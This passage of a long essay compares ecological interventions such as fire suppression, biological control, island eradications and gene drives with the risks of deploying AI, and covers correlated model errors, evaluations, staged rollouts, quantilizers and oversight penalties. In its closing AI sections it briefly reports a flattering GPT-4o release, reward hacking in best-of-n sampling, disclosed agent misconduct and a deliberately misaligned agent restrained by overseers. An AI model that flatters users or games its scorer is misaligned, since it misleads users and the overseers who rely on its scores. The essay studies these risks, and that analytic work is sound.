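Part of this effect is arithmetic. Suppose ten fires burn equal areas, and nine of them kill 10% of the trees while one kills 90%, for an average of 18%. If firefighters put out the nine mild fires, the average rises to 90%, although fewer trees have died. Likewise, burned area can grow faster under suppression and still be smaller in total. Suppression does harm only if the mild fires were useful, for instance because they cleared fuel or left a patchwork of trees of different ages.

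Other simulations show that suppression can greatly reduce burning. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* models a Mediterranean landscape in which strong active firefighting cut the burned area by up to 89%, while a weaker, opportunistic strategy cut it by 9–11%. Without suppression, a harsher climate raised the burned area by up to 64%. The landscape differs from the American West, and a model in which firefighters nearly always control fires provides little evidence about what happens when they can't.

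After a severe fire, a warmer climate can also prevent the old forest from returning, and the land may settle into a different state. *Scaling Ecological Resilience* illustrates this with a New Mexico canyon after the Las Conchas fire of 2011. Kreider's team doesn't treat suppression as the only cause or suggest letting everything burn. Philip Higuera, one of its members, told the University of Montana that accepting more fires when it is safe matters as much as reducing fuel and addressing global warming.

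The case that early success makes later failure larger is stronger for fire suppression than for budworm control, because it is easier to establish how mild fires reduce the danger. It is still uncertain how much of the recent fire damage is due to past suppression.

### Many decisions, similar models

The closest candidate in AI is algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations make decisions with the same or very similar algorithms. The algorithm may make better decisions than the people it replaces, but when it is wrong, all the organisations using it make the same mistake.

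Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can lower the average quality of decisions even without any shock. For example, two companies each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is excellent, and chance decides which company chooses first. A recruiter picks the excellent candidate 50% of the time when choosing from three people and 60% when choosing from two. An algorithm ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 15% and last 25%.

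If both companies use separate recruiters, one of them hires the excellent candidate 80% of the time. If both use the algorithm, the figure falls to 75%, because the second company gets no independent assessment. Yet the algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter, and each company does slightly better by using it whatever the other does. Kleinberg and Raghavan stress that monoculture doesn't always have this effect.

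Their result concerns average quality, but the danger here comes from failures that happen together. Suppose 100 organisations each make a serious error on one day in 100. If their errors are independent, they make about one error a day between them. If they share a model and always err together, they make 100 errors on one day and none on the other 99. The average is the same, but if damage is the square of the number of errors that day, it averages about 2 a day when errors are independent and 100 when they coincide. As with fire, the argument depends on how damage grows with the size of the event. A hundred misfiled invoices on one day may be no worse than one a day for a hundred days, whereas a hundred banks selling the same asset on one day could cause a crash.

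### How often models make the same mistakes

When two language models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered as many as 349 models on one set of tests. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

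Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A surprising event also makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if they share no flaw.

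The correlation also depends on how it is measured. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models' errors on estimation questions correlated at 0.83, but at only about 0.65 once the study limited the influence of extreme values. Some pairs of models are close to independent on some tasks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of just 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, although several other models correlated at 0.90 on average. The same two brands correlated at 0.74 in the forecasting study, so using two companies' models may provide a real second opinion on some tasks and almost none on others.

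Better models seem to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found this, and so did *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models that judge other models' answers. On one benchmark, leading judges from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 between a leading judge and an openly available one.

Progress can still make joint failure less common, even when errors become more correlated. If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors correlate at 0.1, both are wrong on 1.9% of questions. If each is wrong on only 1% and the correlation is 0.9, both are wrong on 0.9%. But in the better pair, the second model is right on only about 10% of the questions the first gets wrong, so it rarely catches the first one's mistakes.

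Average correlations can also understate how often models all fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all 15 were wrong on 3.3% of one set of questions and 3.0% of a harder set. To reproduce those rates, a standard statistical model needed correlations of 0.88 and 0.64, well above the measured averages of 0.46 and 0.38. The paper compares this to a known problem in pricing bundles of loans, where the correlation that fits ordinary losses is too low to fit extreme ones. Its estimates are rough because all the models failed together on only 16 questions in one set and six in the other.

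### What is observed and what is projected

Researchers have observed models making the same errors on tests, but these studies don't measure a large real-world failure caused by many organisations relying on similar models. Financial regulators have warned that trading firms using similar models could sell at the same moment and deepen a crash, but this is a projection.

The idea that early success with AI makes later failure larger is also a projection. Two models' shared errors are present from the first day, unlike the fuel in a forest, which accumulates every year. The danger would grow over time only if organisations handed over more decisions and let their alternatives lapse, for example by dismissing the staff who could do the work without the model. This is plausible, and Holling and Meffe described the same process in resource agencies, but correlations between test answers can't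 show that it is happening.

Economic models also give some reason to doubt that monoculture is very harmful. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the welfare lost in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system can outperform separate ones if it combines many independent estimates. In its simulations, such a system did best, separate algorithms did almost as well, and a single shared algorithm was further behind.

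But combining estimates works well only if their errors differ. For 98.4% of questions on Colombian law, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, yet a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Organisations that want independent judgement may have to keep some less accurate reviewers, human or AI, and accept more routine mistakes.

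## How often interventions go wrong

China's sparrow campaign and Australia's cane toads are famous because they went badly. An intervention that works or has no effect usually attracts much less attention, so a collection of well-known cases will be full of disasters even if disasters are rare.

Suppose a share p of interventions backfire, and a backfire is r times as likely as any other outcome to become well known. Backfires then make up

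pr / (pr + 1 − p)

of the well-known cases. If r is 20, a true backfire rate of 5% fills about half of the record with backfires, and a true rate of 30% fills 90% of it. Nobody knows r, so the famous cases can show how interventions fail but not how often.

To find out how often interventions go wrong, researchers would have to list every intervention of a given kind, regardless of outcome. They would also have to check each one for the same effects over the same length of time and estimate what would have happened without it. The best reviews of ecological interventions fall short of this, but they are much better evidence than a list of disasters.

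### A review of 111 cases

*Evaluating unintended consequences of intentional species introductions and eradications* (Pearson, Clark and Hahn, 2022) reviews the world literature on conservation projects that add or remove species. It covers biological control, eradication, rewilding, assisted migration (moving a species to a place where it may survive better) and gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population). For each of 111 case studies, Pearson and colleagues mapped how the species could interact with the rest of the community and recorded which of those interactions the original researchers had examined.

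| Reported outcome | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Intended effects only | 51% |
| Intended and unintended effects | 26% |
| Unintended effects only | 10% |

The other 13% presumably had no clear effect of either kind. So about three-quarters of the projects achieved at least some of what people wanted, and 36% had unintended effects.

That 36% includes projects whose unintended effects were fairly harmless compared with the project's goals, so it isn't a backfire rate. The most likely backfires are in the 10% with only unintended effects and in an unknown part of the 26%.

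Of the unintended outcomes, 68% were direct effects of the species that people had added or removed, as when the flowerhead weevil ate native thistles. Another 25% came from changes in that species' density or from simple indirect effects, and only 7% came from more complex pathways. Pearson, Clark and Hahn conclude that more formal vetting could have predicted and reduced most of these outcomes. If they are right, the usual lesson drawn from these cases, that ecosystems are too complicated for anyone to foresee the consequences, is mostly wrong.

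A simple pathway is easy to trace afterwards, but beforehand a planner faces many simple pathways, most of which won't cause problems. Foreseeing a problem doesn't always prevent it either, as on Macquarie Island, where managers had expected that rabbits might increase. The 7% is probably too low, since researchers who check only the obvious interactions will miss other effects.

The review suggests that unintended outcomes may be under-reported, because studies that examined more interactions reported them more often. For example, if each interaction had an independent 10% chance of going wrong, a study that checked two would find a problem 19% of the time, and a study that checked ten would find one 65% of the time. The pattern could also arise because ecologists check more interactions when they already suspect a problem.

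*Secondary invasion*, a review of weed control, supports the first explanation. It covers 168 studies of efforts to manage exotic plants, and only 29% of them measured the response of the wider community well enough to evaluate it. In the rest, one invasive plant could have replaced another without the researchers being able to tell.

### Eradications on islands

The total number of attempts is better known for island eradications, because conservationists keep a database of them. In *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (2022), Spatz, Holmes and colleagues analysed 1,550 attempts on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019, 97% of them against mammals. Excluding islands that the species later reinvaded, 1,081 of 1,227 completed attempts (88%) succeeded. The last column of the table below counts reinvasions as failures.

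| Target | Succeeded | Failed | Reinvaded | Success rate | With reinvasions as failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rats | 545 | 74 | 135 | 88% | 72% |
| Goats and other hoofed animals, except pigs | 150 | 13 | 4 | 92% | 90% |
| Cats | 80 | 12 | 5 | 87% | 82% |
| Mice | 51 | 19 | 7 | 73% | 66% |
| All vertebrates | 1,081 | 146 | 167 | 88% | 78% |

Spatz and colleagues warn that people under-report failures, though they expect the effect on the success rate to be small. Even if half of all failures never reached the database, the rate would still be 79%.

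The rate comes mostly from small islands. The median successful rat eradication covered about 10 hectares, and 95% covered less than about 2,600. Little Barrier Island, at about 3,000 hectares, was therefore an unusually large project, and it was also unusually well studied. On islands where people live, the success rate was 82%.

A bigger limitation is that "success" here means only that the target species is gone. *When does invasive species removal lead to ecological recovery?* (Prior, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 151 studies that removed an invasive species and then followed the ecosystem. Most reported positive or mixed results, but in 31% the ecosystem either didn't recover or got worse in some way, such as an increase in another invader. Recovery was more likely where there were few other invaders and little human disturbance. It was no more likely when all the invaders were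 removed than when about 90% were, which suggests that the number of eradications is a poor measure of how much good they did.

Some conservationists think interventions have a much better record than their reputation suggests. Ben Novak and colleagues (2021) reviewed over 140 years of conservation history and found that interventions usually succeeded and rarely did harm. According to Revive & Restore's *A Focus On “Intended Consequences” To Drive Conservation Action*, the notorious cases, such as cane toads in Australia and mongooses in Hawaii, were commercial introductions, not conservation projects. Revive & Restore promotes genetic tools for conservation, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The distinction is still fair, because people who introduce a species to protect a crop have less reason to check how it affects native animals. It also shows how much a failure rate depends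 on which projects are counted.

### What happens when nobody intervenes

Failure rates leave out the places where people did nothing and things got worse. The Hawaiʻi Department of Agriculture's *Field Release of Aprostocetus nitens for Biological Control* (2018) reports that after the gall wasp reached Hawaii in 2005, thousands of coral trees, a group that includes the native wiliwili, lost their leaves or died. Kaufman and Wright describe how the state began looking for a control agent within months, but it didn't approve the release until 2008. Caution contributed to that delay, and some trees died as a result.

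Workers then released 8,000 of the African wasps on five islands. The wasps established themselves at every release site within one to four months, according to *Classical biological control of the erythrina gall wasp, Quadrastichus erythrinae, in Hawaii*. Don't Move Firewood's *Erythrina Gall Wasp* reports that more than 60% of young shoots were free of gall damage by the second year, and that the death rate of wiliwili from gall wasp stress had fallen to 21% by 2011. But the African wasp didn't protect flowers and seeds well enough for the trees to reproduce reliably, so the state proposed a second species in 2018.

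The cassava mealybug, a South American insect, spread through Africa from the 1970s, attacking a root crop that is a staple across much of the continent. Researchers responded by introducing a parasitic wasp from the mealybug's home range. Neuenschwander (1994) reports that the wasp established itself in 26 African countries and reduced the mealybug satisfactorily in most farmers' fields. Economists later estimated that, over 40 years in 27 countries, the project returned about 200 times its cost with cassava valued at world market prices, or 370 to 740 times at African prices. The multiple depends on the assumptions, but at 200 to one, a single success would pay for almost 200 failures of the same cost.

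It wouldn't necessarily pay for a backfire. Suppose an intervention backfires with probability p, leaving people worse off by L than if they had done nothing, and otherwise leaves them better off by G. It is worth trying, on average, if

p < G / (G + L).

If the possible gain and loss are equal, a backfire rate of up to 50% is acceptable. If the loss would be nine times the gain, the limit is 10%. A project may therefore be unjustified despite a high success rate if its rare failures would be very large, and a low success rate doesn't rule out a project that risks little more than its budget.

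### The parachuting cats of Borneo

Retellings can exaggerate failures as well as favor them over successes. In a popular story, the World Health Organization (WHO) sprayed houses in Borneo with DDT to kill mosquitoes that carried malaria. The spray also killed wasps that kept down thatch-eating caterpillars, so people's roofs fell in. Geckos ate the poisoned insects, and cats ate the geckos and died. Rats then multiplied and threatened to spread plague, so the WHO had to parachute in 14,000 cats.

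The Royal Air Force (RAF) did parachute cats into Borneo. On March 9, 1960, the *Straits Times* in Singapore carried an appeal for 30 "flying cats to rout rats", according to Forces News' *Op Cat Drop*. RAF records for that month describe a flight that dropped 7,000 pounds of stores, including "over 20 cats to wage war on rats", at Bario, in the highlands of Sarawak. The people of Kuching, the capital of Sarawak, gave the cats. Newspapers put the number at 23, and the figure of 14,000 has no known source. RattleBag and Rhubarb's *The Truth About the Flying Cats and the Cartons of Stout*, a blog post by someone who obtained the RAF record, adds that the WHO's library had no information about parachuting cats.

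The roof damage is also partly documented. *Deterioration of thatch roofs by moth larvae after house spraying* (Cheng, 1963), published in the WHO's own bulletin, reported it in North Borneo, a separate territory from Sarawak. Borneo History's *Sarawak Cat Drop* says that investigators found 50% more caterpillars and blamed the loss of a parasitic wasp, a much milder effect than houses falling down.

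The link between the spraying and the rats is plausible but less certain. A 1959 WHO field report, quoted by Borneo History, said the rat problem was worse than normal, partly because the spraying had accidentally killed many cats. That is good evidence that people there believed it. O'Shaughnessy (2008), in *Parachuting cats and crushed eggs*, writes only that the spraying "allegedly" poisoned cats. Nobody has confirmed the part about the geckos, and the cats could instead have licked the insecticide off their fur. The RAF record mentions a threat to crops, not plague.

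Even if the less certain points are true, this was probably not a backfire. The spraying protected people from malaria, and the remedy for the rats was about two dozen donated cats, sent on a supply flight. It would count as a mixed outcome in a review like Pearson, Clark and Hahn's. Yet O'Shaughnessy writes that the story influenced the decision to ban DDT spraying, so an exaggerated account of a side effect may have helped end a useful intervention.

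### What the figure would be for AI

The equivalent figure for AI would be the share of deployments that left people worse off than they would have been without the system. We can't calculate it from lists of AI incidents, because they count harms but not deployments. OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 2026. The rate would be about one in 500 if those cases came from 10,000 comparable tasks, but about one in 500 million if they came from 10 billion.

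Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four severe incidents, which is enough to calculate a rate. But the transcripts came from tests and training rather than customer deployments, and the search covered only the most serious kind of misconduct. The count would miss an agent that did its job but slightly misled a customer. It would also miss a feed that made its users a little angrier every day, because no single event would be bad enough to report.

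A better count would start from a random sample of deployments, chosen before anyone knew the results. For example, researchers could sample 500 companies that had just installed an AI system to handle customer complaints. They would decide in advance what to measure besides the company's own target, such as how many customers gave up on a valid refund, and compare the results with those of similar companies that were still a year away from installing the system. That comparison group would let researchers measure what happens without the system, including any harm from slow or careless human staff.

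Any estimate of how often AI deployments go wrong would depend heavily on what researchers measured. As with the ecological studies, researchers who checked ten effects would probably find more problems than those who checked two, so a low rate from a narrow study wouldn't be reassuring. The rate would also need weighting by scale, because a feed with billions of users and a booking assistant at one clinic each count as one deployment, just as clearing a 10-hectare islet and clearing a large island each count as one eradication. Companies deploy most AI systems for commercial reasons, so the good record of conservation projects may be a poor guide to the rate for AI.

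## Testing, limited release and reversal

A mistake matters less if people can undo it. Undoing an intervention has three degrees: stopping the action, recalling what people released (animals, poison or software), and restoring the system to roughly the state it would otherwise have been in.

People can often stop an intervention without being able to recall what they released, or recall it without restoring what was lost. Land managers who regret spraying can stop, but Sun, Müller-Schärer and Schaffner (2022) point out in *Fighting neobiota with neobiota* that this is hardly possible with a released organism. Queensland could stop releasing cane toads but couldn't recall the ones that were already breeding. Even a complete recall may not restore anything. After the authorities in French Polynesia released a predatory snail in 1977, 48 native species of *Partula* snail died out in the wild,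 according to The Conversation. Removing every predatory snail would make the islands safer for any species that survive in captivity, but it couldn't bring back the extinct ones.

Since recall is so hard, ecologists have responded to past failures mainly by doing more before a release.

### Host-range tests

Before releasing an insect to control a weed, researchers list the native and commercially important plants that are related to the weed or chemically similar to it, then test whether the insect will eat them or lay eggs on them. In the United States, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service reviews the results, consults scientists, other agencies, Native American communities and the public, and decides whether and where to allow a release. Testing and permits take 3 to 15 years and cost $1 million to $2 million, according to Undark. Practitioners also follow a voluntary code from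 1999, described by iBiocontrol, which requires that the weed do enough harm to justify releasing a foreign species.

The tests used to be much narrower. Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, report that until 1960 researchers either did no tests or checked only that the insect wouldn't eat crops. Over the next 30 years they tested more of the weed's relatives, but usually ones from the insect's home region. From about 1990 they increasingly included native plants from the place of release.

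Hinz and colleagues also found that 60 of the 457 control agents released against weeds by 2008 had attacked native or useful plants. The rate was much lower for later releases.

| | Until 1960 | 1991–2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control agents that attacked other plants | 18.2% | 9.9% |
| Individual releases that led to such attacks | 14.8% | 5.3% |
| Control agents that could live on another plant without the weed | 12% | 1% |

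A later analysis by Hinz's team, according to Undark, puts the share of control agents with known non-target attacks at nearly 20% before 1960 and about 5% for 2009 to 2016. The 5% will probably rise as more attacks happen and are published. The 2019 review left out releases after 2008 because too little time had passed for either. The fall from 18.2% to 9.9% also narrowly missed statistical significance, though the fall in the rate per release was clear. Better tests and stricter regulators could each explain the improvement.

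Most of the attacks were minor, and the counts include insects that nibbled a plant but couldn't survive on it. Hinz and colleagues found only two control agents, both thistle weevils, that seemed able to reduce native plant populations where people had released them. *Cactoblastis* became a threat by spreading to Florida.

The review identified 132 separate cases of attack, and in 70 of them the information available before the release pointed to the risk. In 58 of the other 62, nobody had tested the plant that the insect attacked. Sun and colleagues put the accuracy of predictions from pre-release tests at more than 99%, but that figure doesn't cover plants that were never tested.

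In the remaining four cases, tests had indicated that the plant was safe. In one, people released insects from a different population than the one they had tested. In another, a beetle ate sunflowers after pollen from its usual host landed on them.

Cage tests can understate or overstate the risk that an introduced insect poses to plants other than its target. Canada released a thistle weevil in 1990 after tests on five native thistles suggested that it was unlikely to attack them, although surveys in Europe had found it on several genera of thistle. It now attacks native species, including the threatened Pitcher's thistle. In South Africa, three beetles ate eggplant in cages, but there were no records of them as eggplant pests in their native range. Researchers released them anyway. One is now abundant and heavily damages its target weed, and so far it has been found in only one eggplant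 patch, on private land.

### Mapping the food web

Host-range tests cover only direct attack, so the falling rates above don't measure indirect effects. Researchers have not regularly looked for these effects, and Sun and colleagues describe pre-release screening for them as a recent proposal.

The simplest screening tool is a qualitative model, which records which species help or harm which others, but not how strongly. *Preventing a series of unfortunate events* (Clark-Wolf, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) proposes using such models to vet both introductions and eradications. In the earlier example of cats, rats and petrels, the model would show that removing cats helps the petrels in one way and hurts them in another. It wouldn't show which effect is stronger, but managers would know to measure the rats' effect before removing the cats.

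An ensemble model runs many versions of the food web, each with different interaction strengths. In that example, the net change in petrels was 0.2 − 0.5b, where b is the damage each unit of rats does. Suppose the managers know only that b lies between 0.2 and 0.5. If all values in that range are equally likely, the petrels lose in a third of the versions, by up to 0.05, and gain in the rest, by up to 0.1. The managers might go ahead on those odds, or remove the rats at the same time.

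Models of small food webs can be right more than 70% of the time, according to the University of Queensland's *Helping prevent eco-interventions from backfiring* (2020). That is modest, since a coin toss would get the direction right half the time, but choosing between two actions requires only knowing which is better. The model also has to include the right species. Greater gliders, tree-dwelling marsupials, disappeared from Australia's Booderee National Park after managers controlled foxes there. Fox control may have led forest owls to eat more gliders, and a map of what foxes eat could easily have left out the owls.

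In *Decision-making under uncertainty for species introductions into ecological networks*, Van Kleunen, Peterson and colleagues combine these methods into a procedure for adding a species. Managers list everything they want to protect, predict which residents the newcomer will interact with, and model the range of outcomes. They then compare the worst cases, decide whether to collect more data, and check their predictions afterwards. The procedure has been applied only to a theoretical case, so there is no evidence yet that it prevents mistakes.

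### The price of caution

Governments now release far fewer new control agents than they did a few decades ago. Undark reports that Hinz and others identified several agents that succeeded in the past but that regulators would probably refuse today. George Heimpel, a biological control researcher at the University of Minnesota, thinks the shift towards avoiding risk may have gone a little too far.

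A test is worth its cost, on average, if

Δp × L > C + D × B,

where Δp is how much the test lowers the chance of serious harm, L is the size of that harm, C is the price of the test, D is the delay in years, and B is the benefit people lose each year while they wait. Take a weed that does $10 million of damage a year, and an insect that would stop it. A $2 million test that takes five years costs $52 million in all, nearly all of it from the delay. If the test lowers the chance of serious harm from 20% to 5%, it pays only when that harm would exceed about $350 million.

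L is that large because the release cannot be reversed. If people could recall the insect after a bad first year, a five-year test would rarely be worth it.

A release can also bring very large benefits. Studies cited by Sun and colleagues, mainly from Australia and South Africa, put the return on weed control programs at between 8 and more than 3,000 times their cost. But among targeted weeds with at least one established control agent, counted country by country, only 36% were heavily damaged, so some of the insects that regulators turn away would have achieved little.

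### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic element that parents pass on to more than the usual half of their offspring. *Confinement Considerations for CRISPR Toxin‐Antidote Gene Drive Systems* distinguishes drives that modify a population, for example by making mosquitoes unable to carry malaria, from drives that suppress it, for example by making females sterile.

In the ideal case, a mosquito with one copy of the drive passes it to all its young, and the drive does the mosquito no harm. If a share p of the population's genes carries the drive, then in the next generation the share is

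1 − (1 − p)².

A perfectly efficient gene drive that starts at a frequency of 1% passes 99% in nine generations, while an ordinary gene with no advantage would stay near 1%. Real drives are less efficient, but a small release may still spread widely.

Esvelt (2025), in *Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation*, argues that releasing a self-propagating drive is a deployment, not a trial. The only robustly demonstrated recall method is a second drive that overwrites the first, and the work Esvelt cites for it was done in yeast. Such a drive might make mosquitoes safe again, but it would leave another engineered change in the population.

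Self-limiting methods avoid this problem. In one of them, workers release male mosquitoes carrying a gene that kills their offspring. *Advancing Malaria Vector Control* reports that this reduced populations of the mosquito that spreads dengue in several field trials, and that the effect fades once the releases stop. But *A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito* notes that repeatedly rearing and releasing huge numbers of mosquitoes is too costly for much of rural Africa.

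*Ecology of Gene Drives* describes threshold drives, which spread only once they are common enough and so tend to stay local. Esvelt favours drives that become ten or a hundred times more common near the release site and then die away. These could carry the same genetic change as a self-propagating drive, so a trial would show whether the change works and how it affects the local ecosystem. Only people living nearby would need to consent.

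In *Response to “Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation”*, Lanzaro and Kormos (2025) object that such a trial would test the wrong product. They want to release a self-propagating drive on remote ocean islands whose mosquitoes are genetically isolated even from those on neighbouring islands. They argue that their drive needs a minimum number of carriers to take hold, so a few escaped mosquitoes are very unlikely to change a whole species. They also say that localized drives can spread unpredictably.

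Esvelt worries that someone could deliberately carry the insects off the island, as people did when they smuggled a rabbit virus from Australia into New Zealand. Lanzaro and Kormos reply that a smuggler could just as easily take a mosquito with a localized drive. This reply is weak because the localized drive should die out wherever the smuggler took it. Their point about the product is stronger, since a trial of a localized drive can't show how a self-propagating one will spread. But a localized trial could come first and catch other problems while people can still reverse them.

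Waiting does harm here too. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, about 95% of them in Africa. There had been no field trials of gene drives when Esvelt wrote in December 2025. In Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*, published in August 2026, the malaria researcher Fredros Okumu urges African countries to test gene drives themselves instead of dismissing them because of rumours. *Malaria control*, an explainer from November 2026, describes the research as nearing Africa and raises the question of who will control it.

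### Watching what happens next

Even good tests miss things, so someone has to monitor the effects after release. Sun and colleagues say this monitoring is "sporadic" because most of the money goes to finding and screening new control agents. Heimpel told Undark that funding dries up once a control agent succeeds, because people no longer consider the species a pest.

Kayri Havens of the Chicago Botanic Garden thinks monitoring should last for years or decades, partly to detect whether hungry insects evolve to eat new plants. Hinz and other specialists think insects could shift to a close relative of the weed but are extremely unlikely to shift to a very different plant, because many genes would have to change together.

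New Zealand funds years of checks and nationwide surveys, which have found occasional attacks on other plants but no major damage. Researchers have used the results to improve their tests. Elsewhere, an absence of reported attacks may partly reflect a lack of checking. Hinz and colleagues suggest this is one reason reported attacks are rarer in Oceania and in African countries other than South Africa.

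In adaptive management, managers treat an intervention as an experiment. They predict the result, measure it and change course if they were wrong. Its record is mixed. At Seadrift Lagoon, the researchers counted carefully and decided, based on the results, to aim for a small population instead of eradication. The Cornell team monitored its bass just as closely but continued the same removal for two decades. In New Brunswick, the forest industry's dependence on spraying must have made it hard to experiment with stopping.

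The method also works only when managers can still change what they are doing. They can set fewer traps next year, but they can do little about toads already released, so monitoring them mostly records the damage.

### Testing AI models and the people who use them

The nearest thing in AI to a host-range test is a pre-release evaluation, in which a developer scores how a model behaves on a set of tasks. The main weakness of these evaluations, as with the insect tests, is that they can miss problems nobody tested for. OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery when it released its flattering version of GPT-4o, just as nobody had tested most of the plants that insects unexpectedly attacked.

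Outside evaluators can test a model on tasks that its developer didn't think of. Several AI companies now give them access, but largely on the companies' own terms. A biologist needs an agency's approval to release an insect in the United States, but as of December 2026, no American agency has a general power to refuse the release of an AI model.

Most of the company evaluations described in earlier sections examined a model on its own. OpenAI's checks on GPT-4o scored the model's answers, and the hacking tests scored whether an agent obtained a secret. Researchers have studied what happens among many users, but either in simulations, as with the agents sharing a budget, or after the product was in wide use, as with the feeds on X. In these cases, the developers tested the model and outsiders later studied its effects on society. It is uncertain how typical this is, because nobody seems to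 have counted how many evaluations follow this pattern.

The comparison makes host-range tests look slightly worse than they are, because biologists now choose the test plants from the country that will receive the insect. A developer could do the same by testing a customer service model with the real complaints, staff and refund rules of the company that plans to use it. Using generic test questions is closer to what biologists did before 1990, when most test plants came from the insect's home region.

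A staged rollout can test the setting where a model is used as well as the model itself. The developer gives the new version to a small random share of users and compares them with everyone else. This catches common harms quickly, but it can easily miss rare ones. If none of n users in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So even if a trial with 10,000 users finds no cases, the harm could still affect up to about 150,000 people in a product with 500 million users.

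That calculation assumes that the harm would appear during the trial and that someone is measuring it. When one person's AI agent affects other people, the trial also has to compare whole groups, as in the earlier clinic example.

### Limiting how hard a system optimizes

Developers can also limit the optimizer itself. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by likelihood. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top 10%.

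In general, a q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

If one ordinary action in 10,000 is disastrous, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing a disastrous one each time it makes a decision. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action will choose a disastrous action every time that action scores best.

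The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. In 1935 entomologists commonly released control agents without testing them, so a quantilizer that imitated them could well have picked the cane toad. The guarantee also weakens over several steps. If a 0.1-quantilizer chooses each step separately, a particular three-step plan can become up to 1,000 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and a commenter on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

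Developers use a similar method called best-of-n sampling. A model writes n answers, a second model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. No answer is more than n times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one, so the bound on expected harm is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an answer with score u has true quality u − u²⁰. Quality then follows the score closely until near the top, where it falls because the highest-scoring answers exploit the scorer's mistakes.

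| Number of answers (n) | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

Choosing from 20 answers is no better here than taking the first one, although the score has nearly doubled.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as n rises or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, it has a single peak. Their method for finding that peak improved results in experiments, but it needs a sample of answers whose true quality is known, which developers lack for slow or hidden harms. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also notes that weaker optimization doesn't repair an unreliable measure.

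An impact penalty takes a different approach and lowers the score of actions that change too much. In attainable utility preservation, the best-known version, the agent maximizes

R(a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(0)| / scale.

Here R(a) is the reward for action a, and Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could still pursue some other goal i after taking it. Qᵢ(0) is the same quantity if the agent does nothing, λ sets how cautious the agent is, and the scale keeps the penalty comparable between situations. An action that greatly changes what the agent could do afterwards gets a large penalty, even if none of the other goals is what people want.

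Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three problems with this. Someone has to calculate every Q, nothing in the method says how large λ should be, and it doesn't guarantee any particular rate of harm. They replace the Qs with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, and adjust λ after every action:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α).

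The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm people will accept, and η is the step size. If α is 5%, one harmful action raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it, so λ holds steady when one action in 20 does harm.

In tests on programming tasks, the method let weaker overseers restrain a stronger agent that had been deliberately misaligned. It also substantially reduced ethical violations in a set of text-based games, with little loss of reward. The rates of harm were close to the chosen targets in both settings.

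This is good evidence about mistakes that people notice at once and can tolerate repeatedly. The method learns from harm that has already happened, so a 5% target may suit badly worded emails but would be absurd for gene drives. The formula does not account for harm that appears years later. The penalty also relies on the default action being safe, but doing nothing was the dangerous choice for the wiliwili in Hawaii in 2005. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that existing impact measures depend on observing the state of the world, which is difficult for agents working in open-ended settings.

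### Hosted models and open weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in one step. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. Biologists cannot recall a released insect nearly as easily, but replacing a model does not undo its effects on people. Users who quit a job on the model's advice have still quit, and people on X kept following the accounts that its algorithm had shown them.

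Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and retrain it, even to remove its safeguards. The developer can take down its own copy and publish a corrected one, but it can't delete other people's copies or make anyone update.

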